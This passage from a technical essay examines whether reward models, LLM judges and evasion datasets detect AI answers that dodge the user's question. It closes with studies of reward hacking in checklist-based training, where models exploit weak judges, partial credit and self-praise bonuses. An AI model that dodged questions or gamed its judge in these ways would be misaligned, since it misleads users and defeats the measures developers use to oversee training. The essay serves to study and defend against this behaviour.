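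The extra term cancels, so r and r′ rank every pair identically and fit the raters' choices equally well. A reward model could add 5 points to every answer about libraries and subtract 5 from every answer about drugs, and comparing answers to the same prompt would not reveal it.

This freedom does no harm in RLHF itself, because the term also cancels in the formula for the best possible assistant. The harmful case is a reward model whose whole score has the form

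r(x, y) = g(y) + c(x)

where g depends only on the answer. The score of such a model changes with the prompt, so it may seem to take the question into account. But the gap between two answers is always g(A) − g(B). If it scores the rota above an honest paragraph about the café, it will do so whatever the manager asked. To catch a dodge, a reward model needs a part of the score that depends on the prompt and the answer together.

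The algebra shows that such a model is possible, but not that training produces one. A reward model starts out as a language model, which has already learned a lot about what text is likely to follow other text, and some rejected answers in the training data are off topic. Both could lead the reward model to take the question into account.

### Vague answers that people did not prefer

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, measured how much reward models and people favour five features of an answer: length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user, and vagueness. For each feature, they took 100 questions and had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to contain more of it, then rewrite that version to contain less. They compared the two rewrites with each other rather than with the original, so that side effects of rewriting would appear in both. Three people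 judged each pair, and the majority choice counted as the human preference.

GPT-4o had to make an answer vague by mentioning many aspects of the subject without much detail on any, then make it specific again by going deeper into the most relevant aspect at roughly the same length. A vague answer about the benefits of exercise might say that it "supports health, and enhances well-being". A specific one might explain that exercise reduces the fat around the organs, which lowers inflammation and the risk of diabetes.

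Four reward models scored the vague answer higher about 61% of the time. They disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the vagueness pairs, which is worse than chance. The disagreement was similarly high for jargon but only about 15% for list formatting. Averaged over the five features, it was 39.4%.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also measured how the difference in each feature between two answers correlated with which answer won. On average, people were slightly less likely to choose the answer with more of a feature (a correlation of −0.12), while a reward model was clearly more likely to choose it (+0.36).

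In the library example, training favoured the evasive answer because most raters picked it. Here, the reward model scored vague answers above specific ones, but people comparing the two did not prefer the vague ones. Some of the problem therefore arises after the rating, and more attentive raters would not fix that part.

The evidence on vagueness has a weakness, though, because three of the researchers judged those pairs themselves. Paid online workers judged the other four features, but the vagueness questions were mostly about research on language processing. The three researchers knew the subject and the purpose of the study. Ordinary raters might have been happier with a broad overview, just as the people learning about pensions were about as satisfied with explanations that taught them nothing.

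In a partial check on 2,500 pairs from the collection on which all four reward models had trained, vagueness was related to which answer annotators preferred in much the same way as in the experiment. So the reward models do not seem to have learned to favour vagueness from those choices. But when only one answer in a training pair had a list, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time, so favouring lists would have helped the reward models predict the annotators' choices.

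Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that vague statements escape penalties because they are hard to prove false. But in their example, the vague answer is a series of labelled headings and the specific one is continuous prose, so a preference for lists could explain some of the apparent preference for vagueness.

Three LLM judges, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, also differed from people most on vagueness and length. They picked the answer that agreed more with the user in roughly 75% to 85% of cases, while people picked it in about half.

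These results seem to conflict with those of Zheng and colleagues, whose reward models often scored deliberately vague replies below open refusals. But the vague replies in that study withheld what the user wanted, while the ones here sound comprehensive. The library reply is not quite like either, because it gives plenty of specific detail about the wrong thing. A reward model corrected for favoring vague answers might even score it higher.

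### Taking the question away

Deleting the question tests more directly whether a reward model uses it. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) did this in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* with reward models that score solutions to math problems. They sampled 32 solutions to each problem, removed or altered part of the reward model's input, and measured how much each score changed.

Deleting the question generally changed the scores least. Deleting the first or second half of the solution changed them more, and deleting everything but the final answer changed them most. Average accuracy on four tests was 64.4% for a single solution. Using one of these reward models to pick the best of 16 solutions raised it to 66.5% with the question and 66.1% without it, so most of the small benefit remained when the question was missing.

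But replacing the question with one from another problem, or changing the numbers in it, moved the scores more than deleting it did, so the reward models were using the question when they had one. A worked solution usually includes the problem's numbers and the goal, so a reader can reconstruct most of the problem from it. Deleting the question therefore removes little information, while changing it makes it contradict the solution. The shared prompt in preference data can't explain why these reward models managed without the question, because they were trained on labels marking each solution as right or wrong, not on pairs.

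Reconstructing the question from the answer is misleading when the answer is a dodge. Someone who saw only the library reply would assume the manager had asked how to run a library on Sundays, and would judge it an excellent answer. Many of Rogers and Norton's listeners seem to have made the same mistake.

The question matters more in ordinary conversation. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used six reward models to score answers from HelpSteer, a collection of chatbot replies that people have rated for helpfulness. When the models were given the true prompt, they scored an answer 0.34 to 0.54 standard deviations higher if people had rated it one standard deviation above other answers to the same prompt. When every prompt was replaced with the same generic instruction, that difference ranged from −0.19 to 0.21. The models lost most or all of their ability to distinguish the answers people found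 more helpful, which is strong evidence that they do not rely on the answer alone.

### Swapping the question

*Poolwise* is mainly about choosing training data from answers to many prompts, but it includes a test that comes close to measuring responsiveness. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski keep an answer fixed, replace its prompt, and record how far the score falls. They call this the mismatch penalty and measure it in standard deviations of the original scores. The replacements include random prompts from the same collection, the most similar prompts in it, and related prompts that a language model wrote to ask for something else. In a further test, the replacement is either part of the original question or a broader question that contains it.

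| Reward model | Random prompt | Related task | Part of the question | Wider question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V2 (Qwen3) | 3.16 | 2.16 | 1.15 | 1.00 |
| Skywork (Llama 3.1) | 3.60 | 2.55 | 1.26 | 1.19 |
| Tulu 3 | 1.09 | 1.08 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| ArmoRM | 3.65 | 1.90 | 0.97 | 0.82 |
| URM | 3.25 | 2.16 | 1.29 | 0.77 |
| DPA | 3.37 | 1.77 | 0.96 | 0.76 |

Pairing an answer with the wrong question clearly changes the score reward models give it. A change in wording alone doesn't explain this, since paraphrasing the original prompt moved the scores by only 0.12 to 0.23 standard deviations on average.

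The random prompts are a weak test of whether a reward model detects dodges, because it can give a low score to a cake recipe that follows a question about tax just because the subjects differ. Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers were almost never fooled by such answers. Even the most similar prompts in the collection gave penalties nearly as large as the random ones, presumably because two real users seldom ask about almost the same thing. Testing for dodges requires a near miss, a prompt that keeps the subject but changes what the user wants to know about it. A low score then suggests that the reward model has compared the answer with the question.

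The two right-hand columns show near misses, with penalties about a third as large as those for random prompts in most of the models. An answer to a whole question normally answers part of it too, so a small penalty for the partial question is reasonable, and 21% to 31% of answers scored at least as well with the part as with the original. An answer to a narrow question leaves a wider one partly unanswered, which is closer to what the library assistant did when it discussed the plan and skipped the objection. The penalties for the wider question are the smallest in the table, but the original question still gave the higher score for at least nine in ten answers, so the reward models usually penalized the omission.

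Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also tested whether learning from pairs causes reward models to neglect the prompt. They trained small reward models on the same data in several ways. With random prompts, the larger of the two model sizes had an average penalty of 2.75 when it learned from each answer's own rating, and 2.00 when it learned only which answer in each pair was better. A third version, which learned only the size of the gap between the two ratings and not their level, had a penalty of 2.38. Learning from choices seems to make a reward model less sensitive to the prompt, though still quite sensitive to it.

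The penalties can also depend on formatting. When the researchers left out the end-of-text marker, the random-prompt penalty fell from 3.16 to 0.51 for one of the Skywork models and from 3.25 to 0.28 for URM. Anyone running the test has to format the text exactly as the reward model's developers did, or a good model may appear to score answers with little regard to the question.

### A swap score for the library reply

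The term c(x) cancels only when comparing answers to the same prompt. A swap score, r(x, y) − r(x′, y), compares the same answer under different prompts, so it includes c(x) − c(x′), which does not depend on the answer. For example, a reward model might give higher scores to any answer that follows a practical question.

One way to correct for this is to score a neutral reply under both prompts as well. The scores in the following example are invented. The first prompt is the manager's objection about the café, and the second asks how Sunday opening would work.

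| Reply | After the café objection | After the practical question | Swap score | Minus the neutral reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rota and story hour | 2.0 | 2.9 | −0.9 | −0.5 |
| Direct reply about the café | 1.6 | 0.2 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| "Thank you for your question" | −1.0 | −0.6 | −0.4 | 0 |

The neutral reply suits both prompts equally badly, so its swap score of −0.4 is an estimate of how much lower the reward model scores any answer after the objection than after the practical question. With that difference removed, the rota still scores 0.5 points lower after the objection than after the practical question, which it does answer, while the direct reply scores 1.8 points higher after the objection.

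But the reward model still gives the rota 2.0 and the direct reply 1.6 when the manager has raised the objection, so training would favour the reply that dodges it. The mismatch with the question lowers the rota's score, but its other qualities raise the score by more. An ordinary comparison shows only the final ranking, while the swap score separates how well a reply fits the question from how attractive it is in general. A developer could use the swap score to flag any answer that does better under a neighbouring question than under the one asked.

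Modrzejewski and Radzikowski ran a similar check with a fixed reply. The original prompt scored higher than random prompts no more often than chance, as it should. But for two of the seven reward models they checked, it scored higher than related tasks more often than chance, so part of those two models' penalties reflects the prompt alone. Subtracting a neutral reply's score is also an imperfect correction, since "Thank you for your question" may sound odder after an objection than after a request. Finally, a swap score depends on the quality of the reward model. A model that ignored the question completely would give every reply a corrected score of zero.

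### Training pairs that change one feature

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to repair their reward models with *counterfactual* pairs, which show what an answer would look like if one feature were different. For vagueness, for example, they looked for training pairs in which neither answer was vague and had GPT-4o make the rejected answer vague. They then paired the vague version with the original preferred answer, still labeled as preferred, and added the new pair to the training data. They used 500 to 1,000 such pairs for each feature.

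The reward models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. The gap between how often people and reward models chose the answer with more of the feature fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Disagreement over vagueness fell most, by about 23 points, though with 100 questions the true drop could be anywhere from 9 to 36 points. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed. Disagreement over lists and over agreement with the user rose by about four or five points, apparently because the reward models had not favoured those features too much before.

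Training on the new preference pairs corrects the reward model's bias toward vague answers, but it doesn't make its scores depend more on the question. The model learns from them that vagueness is bad, which is still a rule about the answer alone. A user who asks for a quick overview may want a general answer, and a reward model that applied this rule too strongly would score that answer too low.

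To teach responsiveness, the pairs would have to vary the question too. Suppose the direct reply beats the rota after the café objection, and the rota beats the direct reply after the practical question. A reward model of the form g(y) + c(x) has the same gap d between the two replies both times, so its total training loss on the two pairs is

−log σ(d) − log σ(−d)

The loss is smallest when d is 0, where it equals 2 log 2, or about 1.39, so the model can do no better than treat both pairs as ties. A reward model that uses the question can bring the loss close to zero, so training on many such pairs would push the model to use the question.

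*RRM*'s remedy works partly on this principle, because an answer that wins under its own prompt can lose under another. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) also reports that comparing answers with random answers to other prompts is effective. But random answers are as easy to reject as random prompts. Crossed pairs built from near misses should be harder and more useful, though someone would have to write the neighbouring question and check that each reply is the better answer to one of the two.

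### Recovering the question from the answer

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, start from the idea that it should be possible to work out a prompt from an answer that deals with it. They took 20,000 prompts with four answers each and trained a decoder, a simple program that predicts a numerical summary of a prompt from a numerical summary of an answer. The four answers to a prompt vary in style, so the decoder should learn to rely on what they share. An answer's alignment score, s, is the squared distance between the decoder's prediction and the summary of the true prompt, so a low s means that the prompt is easy to recover.

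Lu and colleagues then added the difference in s to the usual training on pairs. By their analysis, the ideal result is a new reward

r_new(x, y) = r(x, y) − k · s(x, y)

where k sets how much recoverability counts. In effect, an answer loses points when it gives little clue to what the user asked.

In a test on 300 answers, the decoder gave the original a better alignment score than a longer or more flattering version 87.7% of the time. It did no better than chance at telling preferred answers from rejected ones, getting 48.7% right. This may not be a failure, since a rejected answer is often about the right subject and bad for some other reason. Adding the alignment score raised a nine-billion-parameter reward model's accuracy on RewardBench from 83.22% to 86.83%. Most of the gain came on reasoning problems, while accuracy on ordinary chat and on safety fell by one or two points. Lu and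 colleagues' version of the *RRM* remedy reached 85.93%.

Another of their tests is the closest here to the library reply. They had a model lengthen good answers in two ways. One version stayed on the subject, while the other remained polite and fluent but drifted slightly from what the user had asked. The ordinary reward model scored the first version higher 50.0% of the time, no better than chance. With the alignment score, the figure rose to 64.2%, but the repaired model still scored the drifting answer higher more than a third of the time.

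The result also helps interpret the mismatch penalties. The six reward models in *Poolwise* gave lower scores when a whole answer was paired with the wrong question. Lu and colleagues' ordinary reward model may do the same but still fail to detect when an answer starts on topic and then drifts off it.

Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their method may reward answers that are on topic but wrong. It also conflicts with safety training, since a refusal can look like a change of topic. They therefore switch the alignment score off in extreme cases, which make up about 7% of the training data.

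Recoverability may also be too easy to fake. An assistant could write "you're right to ask about the café" before moving on to the rota, much as the candidate in the debate echoed the question before dodging it. The decoder could then recover the manager's objection from a reply that didn't address it. Lu and colleagues also trained and tested mainly on single exchanges, but the manager objected only after the assistant's first suggestion. To recover the objection, a decoder would have to distinguish the latest message from earlier ones that were also about Sunday opening.

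## Measuring evasion in political interviews and earnings calls

Lu and colleagues' decoder has to infer whether an answer stays on the question, because nobody has labeled the answers that drift from it. Researchers who study politicians and company managers instead compare each question with its reply and label how fully the reply answers it. Tens of thousands of pairs now have such labels. They separate whether a reply answers the question from whether it is correct, while most ratings of AI answers combine the two.

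### Nine labels for a president's reply

The political dataset, CLARITY, contains 3,993 question-and-reply pairs from interviews with US presidents. *SemEval-2026 Task 6* (Thomas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest to build systems that reproduce human labels for these replies. Teams had 3,448 pairs for training and 308 for public testing, and were ranked on a hidden set of 237.

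Interviewers often ask several things at once, and a president may answer one and skip the rest. The organisers therefore had ChatGPT split each question into its separate parts. Annotators checked the split, added any part it had missed, and labelled the reply to each part separately. Suppose the library manager had asked both whether the Sundays had brought the visitors next door and how a rota would work. The assistant's reply would get two labels, so its failure to address the first question would be recorded even though it answered the second well.

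The nine labels belong to three levels of clarity. The definitions below follow *KCLarity at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (Sage and Greco, 2026), and the shares of the training pairs come from *ttda704 at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (Tran and Dinh, 2026).

| Level | Label | What the speaker does | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear reply | Explicit | States the requested information directly | 30.5% |
| Ambivalent | Implicit | Gives the information but leaves the listener to infer it | 14.2% |
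| Ambivalent | General | Speaks too broadly to give the details requested | 11.2% |
| Ambivalent | Partial | Gives only part of the information | 2.3% |
| Ambivalent | Deflection | Starts on the topic, then makes a different point | 11.0% |
| Ambivalent | Dodging | Ignores the question completely | 20.5% |
| Clear non-reply | Declining | Refuses to answer | 4.2% |
| Clear non-reply | Ignorance | Says that they don't know | 3.5% |
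| Clear non-reply | Clarification | Asks what the question means | 2.7% |

If the manager asks "Did Sunday opening cause the rise in visits next door?", then "Yes, it did" is an explicit reply, whether or not it is true. "I don't know" is a clear non-reply. "You would need three people for each Sunday shift" is ambivalent. An annotator could label it dodging, because it ignores the question, or deflection, because it is still about Sunday opening.

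The "ambivalent" category includes implicit replies, which contain the requested information and are fully responsive, so regrouping the nine labels better shows how often these presidents answered. They replied explicitly or implicitly in 45% of the training pairs. They dodged or deflected in 32%, about three times as often as they openly declined to answer, pleaded ignorance or asked for clarification (10%).

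### How often annotators agree

Three annotators labelled each pair in the public test. According to Tran and Dinh, all three chose the same one of the nine labels for 41% of the pairs, two of them did for 49%, and for the other 11% all three differed. Two annotators picked at random would therefore agree about 57% of the time. Some of that is luck, which a statistic called Fleiss' kappa removes. The published kappa implies that chance alone would produce about 18% agreement, so

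(0.57 − 0.18) / (1 − 0.18) ≈ 0.48

on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. For the three levels of clarity, kappa was 0.64. Annotators almost never confused a clear reply with a clear non-reply (0.97), but agreed less about where either of them ends and ambivalence begins (0.65 and 0.71).

Unlike the listeners who missed a dodge in a political debate, these annotators were trained and had the explicit job of comparing each reply with its question, so inattention is unlikely to explain most of their disagreement. In one interview, the president answered a question about whether he would campaign against Senator Joe Lieberman by saying, "I'm going to stay out of Connecticut." Two annotators called this dodging and the third called it an implicit answer. The third annotator has a good case because Connecticut is Lieberman's state, but a reader would have to know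 that to see it.

Annotators split between "deflection" and "dodging" in 16 cases, which hardly matters to someone counting dodges of either kind. The 24 splits between "general" and "implicit" matter more, because there the annotators disagreed about whether a vague reply contained an answer at all.

### What the systems missed

The contest scored systems by macro-F1. For each label, *precision* is the share of a system's uses of the label that are correct, and *recall* is the share of the replies deserving the label that receive it. F1 combines the two:

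F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores of all the labels, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. A system that labelled every reply in the public test ambivalent would score only 0.27 on the three levels.

| | Three levels | Nine labels |
|---|---|---|
| Best entry | 0.89 | 0.68 |
| Organisers' own baseline, as later revised | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| Middle-ranked entry | 0.75 | 0.45 |

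The best entries prompted large language models in several stages instead of training small ones. Sage and Greco gave GPT-5.2 instructions without training it on the data, and it scored 0.74 and 0.50, about as well as a typical entry.

Some systems failed to recognise a refusal when the speaker kept talking. Syed and Pedersen (2026), in *Duluth at SemEval-2026 Task 6*, trained a small language model that misclassified 12 of the 35 clear non-replies in the hidden test as ambivalent. In one of these, from 1992, a president says he is "not going to go into that" and then complains that the interviewer wants to assign blame. Syed and Pedersen suggest the model treated this complaint as partial engagement with the question. A person could make the same mistake with the library reply, which is much longer and contains no refusal.

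One example is weak evidence, however. Syed and Pedersen print three such errors, and the other two are very short counter-questions ("Whose role?") with no surrounding talk. Stronger models also seem to have largely overcome the problem. In *CSE-UOI at SemEval-2026 Task 6*, Tzouvaras, Skianis and Voulodimos (2026) describe a system combining Grok and Gemini models that misread only 2 of the 23 clear non-replies in the public test, compared with 6 for Syed and Pedersen's model.

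Syed and Pedersen's model made a different error that is closer to the library case, mistaking 20 of 117 ambivalent replies for clear ones. In one example from 2016, an interviewer asked whether the president would consider appointing his nominee during a Senate recess if the Senate refused to hold a hearing. He answered that there was plenty of time for the regular process and that he expected hearings and a vote, but never said whether he would consider it. Syed and Pedersen attribute the mistake to his confident tone and the detail about the regular process.

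Larger models have trouble with this too. Tran and Dinh's best system in the public test, built on Grok-4-Fast, recognised only 10 of the 54 replies that annotators had labelled as dodging, though it was right in 10 of the 12 cases where it reported dodging. It labelled about a quarter of the 54 implicit, meaning it found an answer where most annotators had found none. Tran and Dinh think step-by-step reasoning encourages this, because a model that looks hard for a hidden meaning in vague political talk will often find one.

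The easier subtask, which has three levels, does not penalise this error. It counts both dodging and implicit replies as ambivalent, so a system can mistake every dodge for an implicit reply and still get a perfect score. The contest's best result, 0.89, is therefore poor evidence that a model can detect dodges. The nine-label scores are more relevant. Tran and Dinh's entry scored 0.56 in the hidden test, although the winning entry may well recognise more dodges.

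Tzouvaras and colleagues also tried a debate in which Grok and Gemini reviewed each other's reasoning on 50 replies they disagreed about. This changed 16 of the combined system's labels, correcting 8 and making 8 correct ones wrong. The system was wrong about 11% of the replies whose clarity level all three human annotators agreed on, but 33% of those on which only two agreed. A developer could therefore treat disagreement among annotators as a warning that a label is unreliable, instead of training on the majority's choice as if it were certain.

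### Analysts' questions to company managers

Companies hold earnings calls to discuss their results and take questions from financial analysts. *EvasionBench* (Ma, Lin and Yang, 2026) contains question-answer pairs from transcripts of these calls, with 84,000 for training and 1,000 for testing.

It has only three labels. A *direct* reply fully addresses the core of the question. An *intermediate* one gives related context but sidesteps what the analyst asked. A *fully evasive* one ignores the question, refuses to answer or goes off topic. Ma and colleagues first tried five levels, but their annotators agreed too little (kappa below 0.5).

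To produce the training labels, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash labelled each pair independently, and where they agreed, that label was kept. In the 3,645 cases where they disagreed, those two models and GPT-5.2 voted on which label was better. The three models' standards differed, with Opus choosing "direct" in 53% of these cases and GPT-5.2 choosing "intermediate" in 57%. A company that used a single model to penalise evasion would build that model's standard into its assistant.

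One person labelled the test pairs, and a second labelled 100 of them as a check. They agreed on 89, for a kappa of 0.835. Of their 11 disagreements, 10 involved the intermediate label. The kappa measures agreement between two people, although Ma and colleagues at one point present it as agreement between their models and people.

| F1 for each label | Eva-4B | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.2 |
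|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 82.2% | 84.6% | 82.4% | 75.4% |
| Intermediate | 80.1% | 78.3% | 79.3% | 76.1% |
| Fully evasive | 92.4% | 91.0% | 91.5% | 91.2% |
| Average (macro-F1) | 84.9% | 84.6% | 84.4% | 80.9% |

Ma and colleagues trained Eva-4B, a small model, on their data. The gaps between the top three models are too small to mean much with 1,000 test pairs, but it is useful that a cheap model can match the expensive ones that labelled its training data.

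The high scores for detecting fully evasive replies are less impressive than they look, because that label covers both open refusals and silent changes of subject. Refusals often contain phrases such as "we don't provide that granularity", and a model could score well mainly by finding them. Using the same label for both in training would also be a mistake, because it would penalize an assistant as much for honestly saying it couldn't answer as for changing the subject.

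The test set is also a third fully evasive, far more than in real calls. Ma and colleagues cite a study by Gow, Larcker and Zakolyukina in which about 11% of analysts' questions got no answer. An F1 of 92% is what a model would score if it caught 92% of the fully evasive replies and wrongly flagged 4% of the others. If only 11% of replies were evasive, the share of its flags that were correct would be

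(0.92 × 0.11) / (0.92 × 0.11 + 0.04 × 0.89) ≈ 0.74

so about a quarter of the replies it flagged would be innocent. If dodges are rarer still among AI answers, most of the flags could be wrong.

About half of Eva-4B's errors were direct answers that it labeled intermediate, typically because the manager had hedged. One manager, when asked whether something was still expected to happen, said, "We do expect it to occur soon." The annotator labeled this answer direct, but Eva-4B didn't. An assistant trained to avoid the intermediate label might learn to sound more certain than it should.

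Eva-4B also made the opposite mistake. When analysts asked for a number, managers sometimes listed specific actions instead, and the model classified these replies as direct because they were so specific. The library rota is specific in the same way.

### Using the labels on AI answers

None of these studies applied its labels to chatbot replies. Ma and colleagues think theirs might transfer to political interviews and legal depositions, but haven't tested this. Tang and colleagues planted evasive replies in chatbot conversations, but used their own definition of evasion.

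The experiments on AI answers lack these labels. With them, an annotator could sort the wrong answers that Wen and colleagues' evaluators approved into those that addressed the question and those that didn't, even without knowing which option was correct. The facts would still need checking, since a false "yes" counts as an explicit answer.

Presidents and managers often have something to hide, while a chatbot may dodge without any motive. This difference matters less for the definitions than for systems trained on the data, because the definitions describe replies, not intentions. Sage and Greco's scores fell by 0.04 to 0.05 when they tested a model on presidents it hadn't seen in training. Scores may fall further on chatbot replies, since their headed lists and polite thanks differ much more from a president's speech than one president's speech does from another's.

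A harder problem is that the labels apply to questions, but the manager raised an objection. An annotator would first have to rephrase the remark about the café as a question, and there are at least two ways to do that. The labels in this table follow one reasonable reading of the CLARITY definitions.

| Reply to the objection | "Did the café cause the rise?" | "Is there still good reason to expect more visitors?" |
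|---|---|---|
| "I can't tell, so no, I have no good evidence." | Ignorance | Explicit |
| "The café opened in June, after the rise." | Implicit | Implicit |
| "Yes, a third of your residents told a survey they would come." | Dodging | Explicit |
| "Yes, Sunday opening will bring people in." | Dodging | Explicit |
| The rota and story hour | Dodging | Deflection |

Under the first question, an honest concession counts as a non-reply and the survey counts as a dodge, although both address the objection. The second question corrects both errors, but the fourth reply also passes, even though it only repeats the claim the manager has just challenged. Asking both questions doesn't help, because the survey and the repetition get the same pair of labels. To separate them, an annotator has to judge whether the reply gives a reason that the objection doesn't undermine, and neither CLARITY nor EvasionBench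 has a label for that.

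## Training a model against a checklist drawn from the question

A developer could write a checklist for this one conversation that separates a new reason for Sunday opening from a repeated claim, and reward the assistant for meeting its items. This is a *checklist reward*, and researchers often call the list a rubric. Unlike hindsight feedback, it doesn't require anyone to find out what happened after the library opened on Sundays.

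In most versions, a language model reads the user's message, drafts the items and gives each one a weight. An LLM judge then scores every reply on every item. Where an item is exact, such as a word limit, a short program can do the scoring instead. The reward is the weighted average

r = Σ wᵢsᵢ / Σ wᵢ

where sᵢ is the reply's score on item i, from 0 to 1, and wᵢ is the item's weight. If three items have weights of 5, 3 and 2, a reply that meets only the first and last earns 0.7. An ordinary reward model also returns a single number, but nobody can tell from it whether the café mattered.

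### Gains over other training signals

Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, built checklists for 130,000 real requests to chatbots. To make each checklist, they had small models write answers of varying quality and a larger one, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, list the ways an answer could fail. The larger model then scored pairs of new answers on each item, and the researchers used the higher- and lower-scoring answers to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by direct preference optimisation. For comparison, they trained the same model on preferences from two highly rated reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM.

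| Trained on | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench | FollowBench, content only | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 77.3 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 60.0 | 33.5 |
| Skywork | 76.0 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 52.8 | 44.8 |
| ArmoRM | 76.0 | 83.5 | 70.4 | 58.4 | 37.6 |
| Checklists | 78.6 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 66.4 | 36.2 |

IFEval, InFoBench and FollowBench measure how well a model follows detailed instructions, and AlpacaEval covers general conversation. Checklists were the only training signal that improved the model on all four tests and on a fifth, Arena-Hard, although Skywork raised the AlpacaEval score far more. The checklist items seem to have mattered more than the judge's ability. When the same 72-billion-parameter judge scored answers without a checklist, training on its scores lowered the InFoBench result to 76.1.

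The "content" column is the most relevant to dodging. It covers requests with an added condition, such as a question about an interest-rate decision that also asks the model to consider inflation. Training on either reward model made the 7B model worse at meeting such conditions, while training on checklists made it better. Viswanathan and colleagues speculate that other kinds of feedback let a model attend to only part of a request, as the library assistant did.

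Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained a similar model on medical and scientific questions. Their best version outscored a model trained on an LLM judge's overall marks out of ten, by up to 31% on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, and by up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. HealthBench grades answers with doctors' checklists, which may favour a model trained on checklists, so the GPQA-Diamond gain is the more independent evidence.

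Much of the gain also came from having a good answer in advance. In another experiment on HealthBench questions, training on overall marks gave a score of 23.9%. Letting the judge compare each reply with a reference answer raised it to 31.7%, and turning the reference answer into a checklist raised it to 35.9%. Checklists written without the reference answer gave only 32.0%. Gunjal and colleagues also tried one generic list for every question, with items such as being concise and factually correct, but it did worse than question-specific lists because it missed what each question required.

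Checklist training can itself produce something like a dodge. In early experiments by Viswanathan and colleagues, models sometimes wrote a high-level overview of the answer instead of the answer itself. The researchers therefore added a maximum-weight item to every checklist, requiring the reply to address the request directly, without unnecessary or off-topic information, and in a suitable tone.

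### Scoring three replies to the café objection

The manager's objection has three parts that a checklist can use. The first is the claim it disputes, that the rise in visits next door is a reason to open on Sundays. The second is the reason for doubt, that a café opened there in the same month. The third is the evidence that would settle the matter by separating the two causes, such as a count of visits by day of the week.

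Suppose the assistant could give one of three replies. In the dodge, it begins "Good point about the café", thanks the manager and sets out the rota and story hour. In the clumsy reply, it correctly explains, in one rambling, rather brusque paragraph, that the café opened only in June, two months after visits rose. In the concession, it politely says that the café may explain the whole rise and that the assistant has no other evidence for Sunday opening.

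A careless checklist might have four items: acknowledges the concern (weight 3), suggests practical next steps (3), states nothing false (2), and is clear and courteous (2). The dodge scores 1.0 because it meets all four, with its five words about the café counting as acknowledging the concern. The concession offers no next steps and scores 0.7. The clumsy reply also loses the points for courtesy and scores 0.5.

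The next list uses the three parts of the objection.

| Item | Weight | Dodge | Clumsy reply | Concession |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discusses whether the café could explain the rise | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Refutes the objection, gives a reason for Sunday opening that it doesn't affect, or withdraws the claim | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Gives evidence that separates the two causes, or says what evidence would | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
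| States nothing false | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Is clear and courteous | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **Score** | | **0.25** | **0.92** | **0.83** |

In the idealised calculation with β at 0.1, training on the careless list would multiply the odds of the dodge against the clumsy reply by about 150, while training on the second list would divide them by nearly 800. The second list also gives different scores to the two replies that the evasion labels could not separate. A courteous reply citing the survey of residents meets the second item and scores 0.67, while "Yes, Sunday opening will bring people in" scores at most 0.25.

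The right item also needs enough weight. Suppose the developer keeps the careless list and only replaces "acknowledges the concern" with the second item above, still at a weight of 3. The dodge then scores 0.7, level with the concession and ahead of the clumsy reply, because it makes up the lost points by offering next steps and being polite. For the clumsy reply to beat the dodge, the new item needs a weight above 5, the combined weight of the items that the dodge meets and the clumsy reply doesn't. The developer could instead multiply the rest of the score by this item, much as OpenAI multiplies helpfulness by safety, so that a dodge would earn nothing even if its rota were useful.

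### How models exploit the judge and the list

All these scores are reliable only if the judge applies the items correctly. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* by training a model with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. At regular intervals, three leading models re-marked the items that the training judge had newly credited. With the weak judge on medical questions, all three rejected 39% of the new credits early in training and 65% by the end. With the stronger judge, all three rejected 15% to 21%, with no upward trend.

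About a third of the wrong credits went to replies that met only part of an item, and about a fifth to replies that were merely on the right topic. A judge that made the second kind of mistake might credit "Good point about the café" as a discussion of whether the café explained the rise. If it also wrongly credited the item weighted 5, the dodge would score 0.83, the same as the concession.

Many judges do poorly on hard items. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in such rewards, reports that 18 judges had accuracies from about 56% to 85% on the harder half of a set of disputed items, where guessing would give 50%.

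Judges can also reward features that have nothing to do with the checklist items. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* by adding a bonus to an ordinary judge's score whenever a reply had a chosen feature, such as self-praise. Training without a bonus raised a small model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, but training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1. Because the researchers added the bonus themselves, the experiment shows how much damage such a flaw can do but not how common it is.

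The model exploited a bonus sooner when the rewarded feature already tended to appear in good answers. In the runs on instruction following, it took 116 training steps to exploit a bonus for certain words and 478 to exploit one for self-praise. Good answers often thank users and repeat their concern, so a model might discover that shortcut early.

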